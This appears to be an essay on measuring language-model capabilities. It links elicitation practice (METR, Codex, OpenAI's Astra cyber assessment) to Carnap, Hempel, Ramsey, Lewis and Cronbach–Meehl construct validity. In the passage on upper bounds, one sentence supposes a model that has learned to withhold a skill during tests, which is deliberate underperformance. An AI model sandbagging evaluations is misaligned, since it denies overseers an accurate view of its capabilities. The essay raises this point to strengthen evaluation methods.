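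Logic doesn't determine which point to choose, but the purpose of the test may. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. A company worried about lone criminals might therefore set a budget of a few thousand dollars, while one worried about hostile governments would need a far larger budget.

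A control model can help show how much the original model contributed. The evaluator gives an untrained network of the same design the same 500 sums. If the original model reaches 97 percent and the control 2 percent, the sums alone can't explain the success. Chen and colleagues describe a similar comparison. They expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT model, which already had a good grasp of English. Codex did learn faster, but to their surprise it ended up no better than a model trained on code from scratch. They suggest that there was so much code that the head start made no difference to the final result. By this standard, Codex learned to program from its training on code.

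An untrained network may be a poor control. It can't read English, so it might fail on the 500 sums for that reason alone, and the comparison would then show only that the original model knew something useful. A better control would be a model trained on ordinary text with all the arithmetic removed. Training one would be expensive, and someone would have to decide whether prices and dates count as arithmetic, but the developers could describe this control by its training data without first establishing what it can do.

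### Prompts that do the work

Even with a small budget, evaluators may supply the ability they then credit to the model. Filan raised this worry with Barnes, METR's co-founder, in the 2024 interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. He suggested that if the right prompt gets GPT-4 to do something amazing, perhaps the person who found the prompt did the thinking. Barnes proposed developing the prompts on one set of tasks and measuring the results on another. With 50 tasks, for instance, evaluators might look for a method that works on ten of them and then test it on the other 40. A hint that suits only one task won't help with the rest. She considered a prompt fair if it helped across a wide range of tasks, since people could use it all the time.

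Testing a prompt on tasks that weren't used to choose it also guards against luck. Suppose a model gets half of all items right whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts on the same 50 items. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will typically get about 36 right instead of 25. On another 50 items, that prompt will get about 25 right.

Barnes added that the first set of tasks should differ from the second about as much as the second differs from real use. Evaluators can apply this useful rule without deciding what was latent. But it can't distinguish eliciting from teaching, because a model that has just learned to add from 500 sums will also do well on new ones.

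### Where the model ends

Some disagreements about elicitation are really about what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the part that scores possible next tokens. They treat everything else as a background condition, even the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. They defend this with the general rule that the more consistently evaluators hold a feature fixed across all tests of a model, the more sense it makes to treat that feature as part of the model.

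How people describe a result depends on what they count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin cite a study in which splitting the text into tokens differently significantly improved scores on a set of abstract puzzles. On their view, the change brought out more of what the same model could do. Anyone who counts the tokenizer as part of the model would say the researchers had tested a different model.

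Harding and Sharadin say that fine-tuning produces a second model because it changes the weights. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. This creates a problem for the Codex definition, since the model that performs the task after fine-tuning is no longer the one whose capability was in question. Harding and Sharadin treat success after very light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original model. They also suggest that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

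Their rule makes the model's boundary depend on what evaluators happen to do. If every evaluator gave the model a calculator, the calculator would count as part of the model, and taking it away would leave only part of the model. A company can also change instructions that outside testers never see, so the company and the testers may mean different things by the model's name. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely a convention. For safety, it helps to choose the boundary with a particular user in mind. A customer uses the weights with the company's filters and instructions, while a thief who copies the weights can run them without the filters.

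### "Can" and "cannot"

One permitted method is enough to show that a model can do something, provided that the method works reliably and the model is trying in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every permitted method. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so even a strict limit on length leaves too many to try. Even a single prompt is hard to test thoroughly, because a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time will fail 100 times in a row in about one series out of 20, and a 3 percent success rate is enough for some kinds of harm.

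Evaluators can establish only that a particular search for a method failed. To conclude that a model cannot do a task, they need some reason to think the search would have found a method if one existed. Barnes described several kinds of evidence for this. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, its staff had no access to fine-tuning, so they helped the model past obstacles they expected developers to remove soon. For example, a person operated the web browser for it, and testers corrected it when it referred to text that wasn't there. The model still failed at other obstacles, which made it less likely that one missing technique explained its failure.

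METR had also forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of GPT-4 than METR's own testers had. The public found fewer than METR expected, which is some evidence that its testers had searched reasonably well. But this evidence covers only one model and one team, and elicitation methods have changed a great deal since.

Barnes thought it would be more reassuring if fine-tuning failed. Evaluators could collect examples of a judgement that a long task requires, such as whether a strategy is still promising, and train the model to make it. If the model couldn't learn to, it probably couldn't do the whole task either. As with Chen and colleagues' second condition, this works only if the task requires that judgement. In most cases Barnes knew of, a model with enough examples did about as well as people, so she concluded that there was no good evidence of upper bounds on what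 models could do. Evidence of such bounds is weaker still for a model that may have learned to withhold a skill during tests.

OpenAI faced the same asymmetry with GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the criteria reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model reaches this level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

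On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. So OpenAI was saying only that its evidence did not show Astra to be incapable of such attacks, not that Astra could carry them out.

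"We cannot rule it out" is true of any model that nobody has tested, so by itself it conveys very little. OpenAI's statement was informative because it rested on strong evaluation results and because the company acted on it, tightening its security and pausing work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that the model lacked the capability.

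In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. This did not confirm the August statement, because that statement would have been just as true if further tests had cleared the model. The label alone also does not show that Astra had carried out an attack of the kind described, since a company can classify a model as a precaution. A demonstrated attack would establish "can" if it met the framework's conditions, including the one about human intervention. Help Net Security paraphrases that condition as "little or no human guidance", which would allow a tester to give the model a hint halfway through, though the framework's stricter wording would not.

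## Defining several terms at once

When a model gets a sum wrong, it may be unable to add, or it may not have been trying. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a similar difficulty in 1957 against behaviourists, who hoped to define mental states by what people do. Suppose "Anna believes that it will rain" means that she would take an umbrella if she went out. This definition fails if Anna enjoys getting wet, because she may then be certain of rain and still leave the umbrella at home. A behaviourist could add "if she wants to stay dry", but would then have to define that desire by behaviour too. The obvious definition is that she would take an umbrella if she believed it would rain, so each definition uses the term that the other is meant to explain.

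Using a different behaviour as the test doesn't help. Saying "It's going to rain" is a sign of the belief only if Anna wants to be truthful. Her actions depend on her beliefs and desires together, so almost any behaviour is compatible with a given belief if her desires are strange enough.

"Can add" and "is trying to answer" can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a model can add if it gives right answers when it tries, and is trying if it gives right answers whenever it can. Nobody could then apply either phrase without first applying the other. If we ignore lucky guesses, the share of sums a model gets right is the share it tries multiplied by its success rate when it tries, so the score gives us one equation with two unknowns. A model that gets 100 of 200 sums right may have tried them all and succeeded half the time, or tried only 100 and got every one right.

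Harding and Sharadin avoid this circle by explaining "trying" separately, in terms of what best predicts a model's outputs. The alternative is to find more equations, which is roughly how the logical empiricists came to understand the terms of physics.

### Terms that depend on a theory

Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, contains two terms that nobody can define by observation alone. By 1956 Carnap had stopped looking for separate definitions of such terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he built on the mathematician David Hilbert's idea that axioms can give meaning to the terms they contain. Geometry, for example, has an axiom that two points lie on exactly one line, but no separate definitions of points and lines.

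A physical theory also needs some connection with experience. Carnap provided it through correspondence rules, which link theoretical terms to observable ones. In one of his examples, a body that is observably heavier than another has the greater mass. These rules give partial meaning to the terms of what would otherwise be an uninterpreted calculus. A term that appears in no correspondence rule can get some meaning from the laws that connect it with terms that do. In *Carnap's Philosophical Neutrality Between Realism and Instrumentalism*, Friedman traces this view to a monograph Carnap published in 1939.

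The same approach works for a very small theory of language models. Let A be the ability to add two-digit numbers and D the disposition to follow instructions. An evaluator has three tests:

- Test 1 gives instructions to add, such as "Add 23 and 34 and write only the answer."
- Test 2 gives no instructions. The model sees a list of solved sums that ends with an unsolved one, and it has to continue the list.
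- Test 3 gives instructions that involve no arithmetic, such as "Write the word 'table' in capital letters."

The pass mark is 95 percent for tests 2 and 3 but only 85 percent for test 1, because a model that slips one time in 20 at each part of the job will get only about 90 percent of the combined tasks right. Write T₁ for "takes test 1" and P₁ for "takes test 1 and passes", and likewise for the other tests. The theory consists of three sentences about every model:

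T₂ ⊃ (A ≡ P₂)

T₃ ⊃ (D ≡ P₃)

(A and D and T₁) ⊃ P₁

The first two are reduction sentences, and they serve as the correspondence rules for A and D. The third is a law that contains both terms. If a model passes test 2, it has A by the first sentence. If it passes test 3, it has D by the second. By the third, a model with both passes test 1 if it takes it. So the theory implies this prediction:

(P₂ and P₃ and T₁) ⊃ P₁

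The prediction contains neither A nor D. A single model that passes tests 2 and 3 but fails test 1 would refute it. Neither term presupposes the other, because each has its own test.

The theory can still be wrong about particular models without making a false prediction. A model that can add but doesn't use this ability when continuing lists will fail test 2, so the theory counts it as unable to add. If it also fails test 1, no result contradicts the theory. The evaluator would need another sentence about A to detect the mistake, perhaps one that links A to the model's success after further training.

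### One term at a time

Carnap still wanted to exclude meaningless terms, and in 1956 he proposed a criterion that admits theoretical terms one at a time. A term qualifies if some sentence containing it and no other theoretical term implies an observation that would not follow without that sentence. To derive the observation, we may also use the theory and sentences about terms that have already qualified. "Can add" qualifies in the small theory because "every model can add" implies that no model fails test 2.

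If the evaluator drops tests 2 and 3 and keeps only the law about test 1, neither term qualifies. "Every model can add" then implies nothing about test 1 unless we also assume that some model follows instructions. We can't use that assumption until "follows instructions" qualifies, and it can't qualify without "can add". In *Significance and Analyticity*, a paper he gave in 1959, Kaplan found that almost any theory can lose all its significant terms under Carnap's rule if somebody splits its theoretical terms into pairs that always occur together. The theory still makes the same predictions as before. Carnap's rule therefore handles belief and desire badly if they affect behaviour only in combination.

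Kaplan also found that the rule is too permissive. "Mathematical soul", which satisfied Ayer's criterion, can satisfy this one too if two other terms are defined first. A model is "blessed" if it has a mathematical soul and every model can add. A model is "gifted" if it has no mathematical soul or every model follows instructions. "Blessed" qualifies because "every model is blessed" implies that no model fails test 2. "Gifted" qualifies because, if every model is gifted and some model is blessed, then every model follows instructions and no model fails test 3. "Mathematical soul" then qualifies because, if every model has a mathematical soul and some model is gifted, every model again follows instructions. Yet the two definitions only introduced abbreviations.

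Kaplan pointed out that Carnap had applied his rule only to undefined terms, which blocks the trick in its original form. But someone could introduce "blessed" and "gifted" as new undefined terms and adopt the same two sentences as postulates. Carnap's own later account of analytic sentences implies that this would add no empirical content to the theory. It seems better to ask which observations a whole theory rules out than whether each of its terms is empirically meaningful.

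### The theoretician's dilemma

But if the value of the small theory lies in its prediction, the evaluator could apparently keep the prediction and discard the theory. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned this thought into a general argument that a theory's terms are unnecessary. If the terms don't establish connections among observable things, they serve no purpose, and if they do, a law that connects those things directly could replace them.

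Behaviourists liked the conclusion. Skinner had argued that if a stimulus determines some inner state and the state determines the response, psychologists may as well study how the response depends on the stimulus. Clark Hull, another behaviourist, disagreed. He thought a training session that ended long ago couldn't cause what an animal does today, so something in the animal now must cause it, which he called habit strength. Hempel found this a little metaphysical, but he saw a sound point about method in it. Laws that link events separated in time or space, with nothing connecting them, have often turned out to be narrow and full of exceptions.

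Some theoretical terms are dispensable. Hempel's example is specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This rule also covers some heavy woods and hollow iron spheres, which are exceptions to "wood floats on water and iron sinks." Because specific gravity has an explicit definition, "weight divided by volume" can replace it without any loss of meaning.

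A and D have no such definitions, because their meaning is only partial, but a theorem the logician William Craig published in 1953 covers them too. Craig proved that if people can check mechanically which words belong to a theory, which sentences are its axioms and which steps of reasoning are valid, then there is a second theory, written entirely in the observational words, with exactly the same observational consequences. He constructed it by listing all of those consequences and making at least one equivalent form of each an axiom.

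For the small theory, the one prediction can replace Craig's list, because everything the theory implies about test results follows from it. To see this, take any set of results in which no model passed tests 2 and 3 but failed test 1. If A belongs to exactly the models that passed test 2, and D to exactly those that passed test 3, then all three sentences are true.

Hempel accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion of the dilemma, partly on grounds of economy. Craig's list is always infinite, even when a few axioms would do, and Craig himself thought that the axioms on his list "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Economy matters for finite theories as well. Carnap's four ways of measuring a current implied six claims that one method agrees with another, and 20 tests of addition would imply 190. None of these claims follows from the others, since a model may have taken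 only the two tests in question. With the term A, an evaluator needs only 20 reduction sentences, one for each test.

A stronger reason is that scientists also use theories to make inductive predictions. Hempel describes a theory in which white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and ignites at 30 °C. A substance could have the first five properties without being white phosphorus, so the theory doesn't logically imply that a substance with those properties will ignite at 30 °C. The theory's only observational consequences are truths of logic, so Craig's replacement would contain only those. But a chemist who finds all five properties together has good reason to think the substance is white phosphorus, and therefore to expect it to ignite at 30 °C.

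Evaluators routinely use a model's results on some tests to predict how it will do on others. If a model adds correctly when the numbers are written in digits, in words and in several languages, it can probably add, so it will probably total a shopping bill correctly, even though none of those results logically implies that it will. An evaluator limited to what the results strictly imply could not make this prediction.

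Hempel also thought that theoretical terms help scientists discover new laws. When scientists posit an electric current or an unconscious mechanism, they treat its observable effects as symptoms, so they look for others. He concluded that the dilemma rests on the false premise that a theory's only purpose is to connect observations deductively. Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that by 1969 Hempel had come to regard the picture of theories behind this paper as misleading, though not strictly untenable. His points about economy and inductive prediction don't depend much on the details of that picture.

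### Ramsey sentences

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a neater way to remove theoretical terms in 1929. He replaced each of them with a variable and put "there are properties such that" in front. The Ramsey sentence of the small theory is:

There are properties X and Y such that, for every model,

T₂ ⊃ (X ≡ P₂)

T₃ ⊃ (Y ≡ P₃)

(X and Y and T₁) ⊃ P₁

The prediction still follows without the names "A" and "D". If X and Y are any two properties that meet these conditions, a model that passes test 2 has X and a model that passes test 3 has Y, so a model that passes both will pass test 1 if it takes it. In general, a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same observational consequences.

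Carnap thought of this device himself and presented it as his own at a 1955 conference in Los Angeles. Psillos (2000), in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*, prints a letter in which Carnap told Hempel that he had since read the end of Hempel's paper on the dilemma and seen a reference to Ramsey. He looked up the passage in his own copy of Ramsey's book and found that he had underlined it years before.

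Carnap used the Ramsey sentence to separate what a theory claims about the world from what it contributes to the meaning of its terms. Write R for the Ramsey sentence and T for the original theory. T is logically equivalent to these two sentences together:

R

R ⊃ T

R contains the theory's factual content. The second sentence, which philosophers now call the Carnap sentence, stipulates that if any properties meet the theory's conditions, A and D do. It implies no observation. Dividing the whole theory this way separates definition from law better than sorting the reduction sentences one by one.

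Hempel remarked that Ramsey's method avoids hypothetical entities only in name, since the sentence still asserts that certain properties exist, without guaranteeing that people can observe them. The method is also awkward for everyday claims. Carnap's example was a report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. Without the word "temperature", the report has to include the entire theory of temperature, because otherwise we would learn only that some quantity had a certain value.

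A further problem arises for language models that have taken none of the tests. "This model can add" becomes "There are properties X and Y that meet the three conditions, and this model has X." That is true, because we can choose an X that applies to the model. But we can also choose an X that doesn't, so "There are properties X and Y that meet the three conditions, and this model lacks X" is true too. If the second sentence is how we say that the model can't add, then it is correct to say both that the model can add and that it can't.

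### Lewis's definitions

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, claimed that people can define all the new terms of a theory explicitly, provided that they define them together. He didn't divide words into theoretical and observational ones. His division was between the terms that a theory introduces and the old terms that people already understood, wherever they got them. For the small theory, his definitions would be:

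A is the first member of the only pair of properties (X, Y) that meets the theory's conditions.

D is the second member of that pair.

The definition of A contains the names of the tests, some logic, and the variables X and Y. Neither this definition nor that of D contains A or D, so a reader can replace both terms with words understood beforehand, as Carnap's general rule for definitions requires. A and D still depend on each other, because whether a property can play the part of A depends on whether some other property can play the part of D. This dependence is no worse than the one between two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose difference is 4. Each equation contains both unknowns, but the two together have one solution, 7 and 3.

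*Psychophysical and Theoretical* applies the method to common-sense psychology, which Lewis treats as a theory even though it is "folk science rather than professional science". Belief and desire are then the states that together play certain roles in producing what people do. Chisholm and Geach were right that no one can define belief without bringing in desire, but the definition can bring desire in as a variable. The theory's links to other things people understand, such as what someone has just seen, help determine which states the variables stand for.

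Lewis called a set of entities that meets a theory's conditions a realisation of the theory. A theory can have no realisation or several, just as an equation can have no solution or several. If a theory has none, Lewis held that its terms name nothing. "Phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things release, is an example. But if some entities come close to fitting, he was willing to let the terms name those. If a theory has several realisations, he again held that its terms name nothing, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

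Carnap preferred to allow the arbitrary choice. In a 1959 lecture, he defined theoretical terms using Hilbert's operator, which selects one of the things that fit a description without specifying which one. Psillos explains that Carnap welcomed this indeterminacy because physicists want to be able to add postulates later and make their terms more precise.

Suppose three models have taken none of the tests. The small theory allows each of them to have A or lack it, so it has at least eight realisations. Under Lewis's rule, A therefore names nothing. Lewis held that a sentence ascribing a property is false if the property's name refers to nothing, so "This model can add" would be false even of a model with a perfect score on test 2.

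Lewis warned that anyone who used only an observation language might well run into multiple realisations. His own old terms could include words like "because", so the evaluator could strengthen the theory by adding that models pass test 2 because they have A. This excludes many candidates for A, such as being on a certain list of models, since being on a list doesn't make a model answer correctly. But as Lewis observed, a stronger theory is also more likely to have no realisation. If some models pass because they carry digits and others because they have memorised the sums, there may be no single property that explains every pass.

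### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what those parts or relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowledge of structure alone would be almost worthless. Given enough things, we can find relations that arrange them in any structure, because any way of grouping or pairing them counts as a relation. So when we learn that some relation gives a collection of things a certain structure, we learn only how many things there are. Philosophers later saw that Newman's objection applies to Ramsey sentences.

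Suppose a theory describes a chain of seven unseen parts of a model, each of which passes its result to the next. The theory's Ramsey sentence replaces "passes its result to" with a variable, so it requires only that some relation put seven unseen things in order. Any seven things stand in such a relation, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The small theory has the same weakness. Its Ramsey sentence is true whenever its prediction is true, since we can let X be the property of having passed test 2 and Y the property of having passed test 3. The evaluator meant to claim that models have an ability that explains their scores, but the Ramsey sentence adds nothing to the prediction. The Ramsey sentence of Hempel's phosphorus theory is even weaker. It is true no matter how any substance behaves, because all the theory's conditions hold trivially if X and Y are properties that nothing has.

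Lewis had already answered a related argument by John Winnie, who claimed to prove that no theory can have only one realisation. Winnie allowed an old word such as "is bigger than" to change its meaning when applied to unobserved things. Lewis saw no reason to permit this, and without it the proof doesn't apply to theories that contain such words. The same answer helps against Newman. If "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning for unseen parts, then seven unrelated things can't satisfy the theory, because it requires parts that affect one another. But a strict empiricist can't give this answer without first explaining what "causes" means where nobody can observe anything.

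The main reply to Newman restricts which properties the variables can stand for. It draws on Lewis's view, developed in the 1980s, that some properties are more natural than others. Natural properties, such as mass and charge, make things genuinely alike and appear in laws. Being either a teapot or a prime number is a property only in the sense that we can list the things that have it. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004) describes Lewis as holding that the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. If every grouping of things were admissible, making a theory true would be far too easy. Preferring natural properties prevents this.

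With this restriction, the Ramsey sentence of the small theory can be false even if its prediction is true. For example, 70 models might pass test 2, of which 40 add by carrying digits, 20 have memorised the sums, and 10 send them to a hidden calculator. These models may have nothing in common except that they pass. There may then be no natural property that can serve as X, in which case the evaluator is wrong to speak of one ability behind the scores.

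Newman had considered and rejected a restriction of this kind. He asked how anyone could tell the important relations from the trivial ones if all we know about them is which things they connect. Importance would have to be a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which he thought absurd. How natural a property must be is also unclear. If only the properties of fundamental physics are natural enough, no ability to add will qualify, because very different machines can add. If the standard is much looser, the property of having passed test 2 may no longer be excluded.

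These are serious difficulties for anyone who wants to define every term by observation, since "natural" is not an observational word. But using the word doesn't make the definition of A circular, because people can explain "natural" without mentioning any ability. Newman's question also has at least a partial answer, because evaluators can consider the predictions a property supports as well as the models it covers. If the models that passed test 2 share a way of adding, they should also do well on some fourth test that played no part in the theory, whereas a mere list of those models gives no reason to expect this.

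## Networks of tests and laws

Psychologists faced the evaluator's problem long before language models existed, because there is no answer key for how anxious a person is. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what researchers should find out about a test before publishing it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed one of the committee's ideas and proposed that a construct, an unobserved property that a test is meant to measure, gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations.

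Many tests do not need construct validity. An employer who wants to predict how well applicants will work can compare their test scores with their later work, which serves as the criterion (predictive validity). A test of two-digit addition can rely on content validity, because an evaluator can list all 8,100 sums and draw a fair sample. Construct validity matters when nobody accepts any criterion or list of items as fully adequate, as with "can reason".

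### Anxiety and its laws

In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, students' scores on a questionnaire correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Reporting this number requires no theory. But if a psychologist offers it as evidence that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition.

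More results can help decide between these explanations. Suppose the questionnaire also correlates 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aims and values are close to zero. A measure of ambition should correlate with vocational aims, so the near-zero results count against ambition as much as the other results count for anxiety.

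Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws a nomological network. Some of its laws connect observable things with each other, some connect constructs with observable things, and some connect constructs with other constructs. The laws may be only statistical tendencies. A construct is scientifically admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve something observable.

The idea draws heavily on the logical empiricists. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) connects it with Hempel's picture of concepts as knots and laws as threads, from a book he published in 1952. Cronbach and Meehl refer readers to Hempel and Carnap, and they thank Herbert Feigl, who had helped name logical positivism.

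On this view, two procedures can measure the same thing even if nobody could ever use both on the same object. Physicists use one concept of temperature for the sun and for the air in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because one well-supported theory covers both. Bridgman would have counted these as two concepts. Carnap's reduction sentences allow a single concept, but they imply a factual claim only about things that undergo both tests.

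A concept defined by a network of laws is vague when few of the laws are known. Psychologists know few of the laws about anxiety, so they don't yet know exactly what anxiety is. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, but they show by example that a sketchy network can still be useful. One scale of a personality questionnaire came from studies of hospital patients with a diagnosis of "psychopathic personality". Later researchers found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot somebody, and also among professional actors, as clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write a description of observable behaviour that covers both "trigger-happy hunters and Broadway actors". The clinicians had no such description, but their loose hypotheses about personality were enough to get the predictions right.

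### Convergent and discriminant validity

Tests of the same construct should correlate well with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity, and less well with tests of other things, which they call discriminant validity. In an invented example, an evaluator gives 100 models four tests, two about sums and two about capital cities. For each subject, one test has typed answers and the other is multiple-choice.

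| | Sums, typed | Sums, multiple choice | Capitals, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Capitals, typed | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Capitals, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The two tests of sums correlate at 0.70 and the two tests of capitals at 0.65, so there is convergent validity. Most correlations between sums and capitals are only 0.20, which is good evidence of discriminant validity. However, the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.45. They share a format but no subject matter, so some models are probably better than others at choosing from a list of options, whatever the question.

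If the evaluator had given only the typed and multiple-choice tests of sums, the correlation of 0.70 would have looked just as good, and the evaluator would have had no evidence that the format affects scores. If both tests had been multiple-choice, their correlation might have been even higher, partly because they shared a format.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to turn such correlations into rough limits. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share due to creativity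 is 36 percent, so that share would lie between 36 and 84 percent. An evaluator who reports such a range gives readers more information than one who declares a benchmark "valid".

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists still disagree about what makes a test valid, and Freiesleben compares three accounts to see which suits language models. The simplest is the causal account, given by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this account, an addition test is valid if the models differ in some real property that makes them get more or fewer sums right, so the capability can explain the score.

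Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strong. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it does. Researchers who study the insides of models have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring a model's reasoning. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such language is useful for describing and predicting what models do. The defender could also identify the capability with behaviour. But a model's behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so the account would no longer be causal and would resemble Cronbach and Meehl's.

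The inferential account instead defines validity by whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued for a single concept of validity that also includes the values behind an interpretation and the social consequences of using the scores. Michael Kane later refined the approach. On this account, a score of 97 percent on sums might be valid for choosing a model to total shopping bills but not for choosing one to teach children arithmetic. Freiesleben objects that validity becomes so broad that it is hard to tell when anyone has established it. The account also does little to clarify what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben reports that Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

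The remaining account, the nomological one, requires researchers to write down how reasoning relates to memory, particular tasks and so on. It doesn't require reasoning to be a real thing inside the model. Freiesleben allows that the accounts may complement each other. A network would supply the theory, inferences would govern its use, and researchers would add causes where they can find them.

This is a reasonable place to begin with a disputed word, but most people also want a capability claim to explain a model's scores. An evaluator who establishes only that the scores fit the network may predict how the model will do on other tests, but she hasn't shown that it got the answers right because it can reason. Freiesleben replies that any such causes would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of one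 construct may hardly correlate if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

### A human theory of reasoning

For "reasoning", Freiesleben proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework for measuring human abilities. One proposed definition of AGI also builds on it. The lowest of the theory's three layers contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle layer contains broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top layer is a general factor, *g*, which psychologists introduce because people who do well in one broad capability tend to do well in the others.

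In CHC, a person's level of reasoning is a weighted average of how they do on certain tasks, including sequences, logical syllogisms and planning problems. So an evaluator would begin with the tasks. One item might be to find the number that comes after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which is 21. She would check that the items represent the task fairly, that the models haven't seen them in training, and that her scores agree with those from somebody else's benchmark of the same task (concurrent validity). If people want to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, she would also check that they predict success at that (criterion validity).

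She would wait until then to combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare it with other capabilities. In Freiesleben's example, the network predicts that the reasoning score will correlate positively with working memory and not correlate with emotional intelligence. A benchmark made only of number sequences could pass some of these checks, but it would leave out most of what CHC includes under reasoning.

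Freiesleben knows that CHC is a theory of people. He uses it because readers who hear that a model can reason will expect of it what they would expect of a person who can reason, so the technical meaning should start close to the ordinary one. He accepts that the network for models may eventually look different.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues against importing CHC at all because models, unlike people, can memorise test sets in training and have abilities that depend on a known design parameter, such as size. Kearns also describes an attempt by Ilić and Gignac, who in 2024 took 591 models from a public leaderboard and assigned its tests to CHC capabilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They couldn't get an acceptable fit. The statistical model that did fit had one factor combining reading, writing and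 specialised knowledge, and a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores.

This is weak evidence against a direct transfer, because the leaderboard's tests weren't written with CHC in mind. It also raises a more specific problem for Freiesleben's example. If nearly all scores rise together from one model to the next, a test of emotional intelligence will probably correlate with a test of reasoning. The evaluator would then have to conclude that one of the tests is bad, that the two abilities are connected in models, or that something else, such as size, raises both.

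### Can a network single out one property?

Freiesleben quotes a more basic objection from Borsboom and his co-authors: "Few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology can be unambiguously identified in this way." A network identifies a construct by its relations to other things, and several different properties may have the same relations. Philosophers found the same problem with Ramsey sentences, since several sets of properties can make such a sentence true.

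Suppose the network requires only that X correlate with good scores on sequences and syllogisms and with a good working memory. Reasoning may fit this description, but so may a tendency to follow instructions carefully, or just more training. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been sparse because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests. Language models can be tested on any number of benchmarks, so the networks for their capabilities can be much more detailed.

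He is right that more tests can exclude rival explanations, as the result about vocational aims did for the anxiety questionnaire, but only if the rivals predict different results. A hundred more multiple-choice puzzles would do little to rule out "follows instructions", while a test with no instructions might separate it from reasoning. For language models, the most obvious rival to almost any broad capability is size, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. The number of parameters in a model can fill much the same place in the network as "reasoning", even though it is not an ability.

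### Checking tests against tests

An evaluator who follows Cronbach and Meehl checks a reasoning test against a memory test, and may well have checked the memory test against a reasoning test. Whether this is circular depends on whether the results could have contradicted her predictions.

Sometimes a new test agrees with an old one only because its items were chosen to agree. Suppose a researcher has an old addition test, the scores of 30 models on it, and 200 candidate items for a new test. The new items are worthless, because every model answers them at random. She keeps the 20 items whose results agree best with the old scores. By luck alone, the new test will have a correlation of about 0.8 with the old one on those 30 models. This correlation is not evidence that the new test measures addition, because it results from how she chose the items. On 30 other models, the correlation should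 be about zero.

Two teams could write addition tests independently and then run both on the same models. If the scores correlate, each test supports the other, and this mutual support isn't empty because the scores might have been unrelated. Similarly, Carnap's two reduction sentences together imply something that results can refute.

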